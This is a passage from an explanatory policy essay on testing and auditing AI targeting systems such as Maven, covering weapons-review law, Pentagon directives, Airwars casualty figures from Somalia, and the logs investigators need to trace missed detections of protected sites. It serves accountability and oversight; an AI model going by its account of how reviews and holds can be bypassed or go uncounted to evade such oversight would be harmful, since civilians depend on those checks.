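The people who review holds also need testing. Testers can place known protected sites in the reviewers' queue, without telling them which ones, and count how many they release. The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill from Mark Kelly, would have the Pentagon's test office publish benchmarks that cover how well people and machines work together.

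### What weapons reviews require

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The ICRC holds that the law already prohibits weapons that users cannot reliably direct at a specific military objective. A reviewer can hardly judge reliability without a measured miss rate, so lawyers have good reason to demand tests under the article. But the article sets no test method or threshold and does not require a state to publish the result.

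The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but its Directive 3000.09 also requires legal reviews. The directive requires realistic tests against an adaptive enemy, and further tests after changes to the software or the operating environment. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them before fielding. Among other things, they verify that the design and intended use account for "risks to non-targets".

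Much remains open to discretion:

- **The threshold.** Officials decide what counts as an acceptable level of risk, and the directive does not ask for separate miss rates for hospitals, schools or wounded people.
- **The scope.** The directive excludes cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapons, which probably leaves out planning software such as Maven. Weapons that engage only targets selected by an operator need testing but not the senior review. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system.
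- **The definition of failure.** An "unintended engagement" is an attack on something that commanders or operators did not intend to target. Planners appear to have intended to hit the building in Minab, because their file described it as military. On a narrow reading, a test program could leave out exactly that kind of mistake.
- **Waivers.** The deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since passed a provision on notification of such waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

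Outsiders cannot easily check how officials use this discretion. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

The 2023 text may soon change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the deadline fell in early September. No new version appears to be public.

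Congress may add firmer rules. A defense bill that a Senate committee finished on 10 June would require a repository of failures and near misses, and records of the data and logic behind target selection, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The House version was less specific, and in the summer it was uncertain whether the Senate's text would survive. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's budget request would cut the test office's funding by two thirds, and a duty to test thoroughly would achieve little if the office could not afford to run 3,840 cases.

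### Maven in Somalia

Test results cannot show what happens once commanders change how often they strike or how much evidence they demand. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for Airwars published on 18 November, is an attempt to find out from casualty records. It compares the two years before December 2017 with the two years after, because the US military introduced Maven's computer vision at Baledogle air base in Somalia that month, according to Manson's reporting. Bot Mutiny gives the figures, which come from Airwars' records of strikes attributed to US forces.

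| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | Roughly 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The minimum count of civilian deaths more than tripled, but strikes also more than doubled. If each strike had killed as many civilians as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The greater number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike for about 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but roughly 9 strikes did so in the earlier period and a little over 30 in the later one, so chance could explain the difference.

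Other changes came at almost the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised the death toll without AI. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used Maven, so outsiders cannot compare strikes with and without it under the same rules.

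Maven could still have increased civilian deaths by contributing to the rise in strikes, even if each strike was no more careless than before. One purpose of the program was to find more targets faster.

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026, The Intercept version) concludes that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that conclusion because they show no fall in harm, but they do not rule out a modest benefit that looser rules outweighed. They also do not provide a missed-detection rate, because nobody knows how many civilians the system had in view or how it classified them.

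Palantir replied that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The published reply includes no casualty figures or test results. The company or the Pentagon could answer the study directly by releasing any evidence they have of fewer civilian deaths per strike under comparable rules.

Shabibi also describes how, during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven's detector picked out a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, and two men died. A survivor named Barakat, who lost an arm, said that he and two friends were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. A test of vehicle detection would count this as a success, but if Barakat's account is right, it was also a missed detection of three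 civilians. A detector that finds more vehicles but is no better at telling who is inside can put more civilians in danger.

### Why missed detections go uncounted

The software raises no alarm when it misses a protected person, so its operators learn of the mistake only if someone later establishes who was there. On 1 April 2018, an American strike near El Buur, Somalia, killed a woman and a child. US Africa Command announced the next day that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians, and admitted the two deaths only a year later (The Intercept, 2019). According to the Pulitzer Center (2023), the Pentagon's inquiry found that the crew had followed standard procedures.

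As of February 2020, the command had acknowledged only those two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia. According to The Intercept (2020), its own files listed seven reports from the first half of 2019 alone, alleging at least 18 civilians killed or wounded. By the official count, one of the 153 strikes that Airwars recorded after Maven's arrival harmed civilians. By Airwars' own data, more than one in five did. Airwars' figures depend on local reports, some of which may be wrong, but a gap that wide makes the official count useless as a measure of missed detections.

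A military may admit to causing civilian deaths only later, or not at all. In 2026 the Pentagon accepted that two strikes in Yemen the year before had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). *Somali Civilian Deaths Intensify Scrutiny of US Operations* summarizes a Guardian investigation that found a US strike on Jamaame in November 2025 killed at least 12 civilians, deaths the military has not admitted causing.

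The number of known misses is the true number multiplied by the chance that someone investigates and the chance that the investigation finds the mistake. If a system misses 40 sites, investigators look into a quarter of them, and half of those investigations find the mistake, 5 misses will be known. Halving the number of investigations would cut that figure to 2 or 3 with no improvement in the system. Because the Pentagon has cut its civilian-harm staff, a falling count would be weak evidence of greater care.

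Investigating a random sample of strikes, including those that drew no complaint, would give a fairer estimate of missed detections. Reviewers can also sample targets that the software cleared for attack but nobody attacked. Any protected site among them is a miss that the force can study before anyone dies from it.

### What investigators need from the records

Witnesses and site visits can establish who died, but only the system's own records can show whether it failed to recognize them as protected or recognized them and attacked anyway.

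| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Original images and sensor data, with times and positions | Could the sensor have shown that the site was protected? |
| Model version, compression and thresholds | Does the same system make the same mistake on a replay? |
| No-strike list version, date and every search | Was the site on the list, and did the software search for the final aimpoint? |
| Output of each check, including "could not tell" | Which checks raised an alarm, and which never ran? |
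| Holds, with start and end times | Did an alarm stop the attack, and for how long? |
| Overrides, with the person, the reason and the evidence on screen | Who released the hold, and what did they know? |

If an image clearly shows an ambulance but the log has no alarm, the system probably missed it. When the log shows an ambulance alarm, a hold and a release eight seconds later, the reviewer probably failed to respect the ambulance's protected status. Outside observers cannot tell these cases apart without the hold and override records.

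The records have to cover every strike, since nobody knows in advance which ones will lead to a complaint, and they have to be kept for a long time. A force that deleted its files after six months would have had nothing to replay by the time the Africa command admitted the deaths at El Buur. Someone outside the unit that fired should hold a copy that the unit cannot alter. Much of this material will stay secret, but a military can publish how many strikes it sampled, how many missed detections it found in each class, and how many holds its officers overrode.
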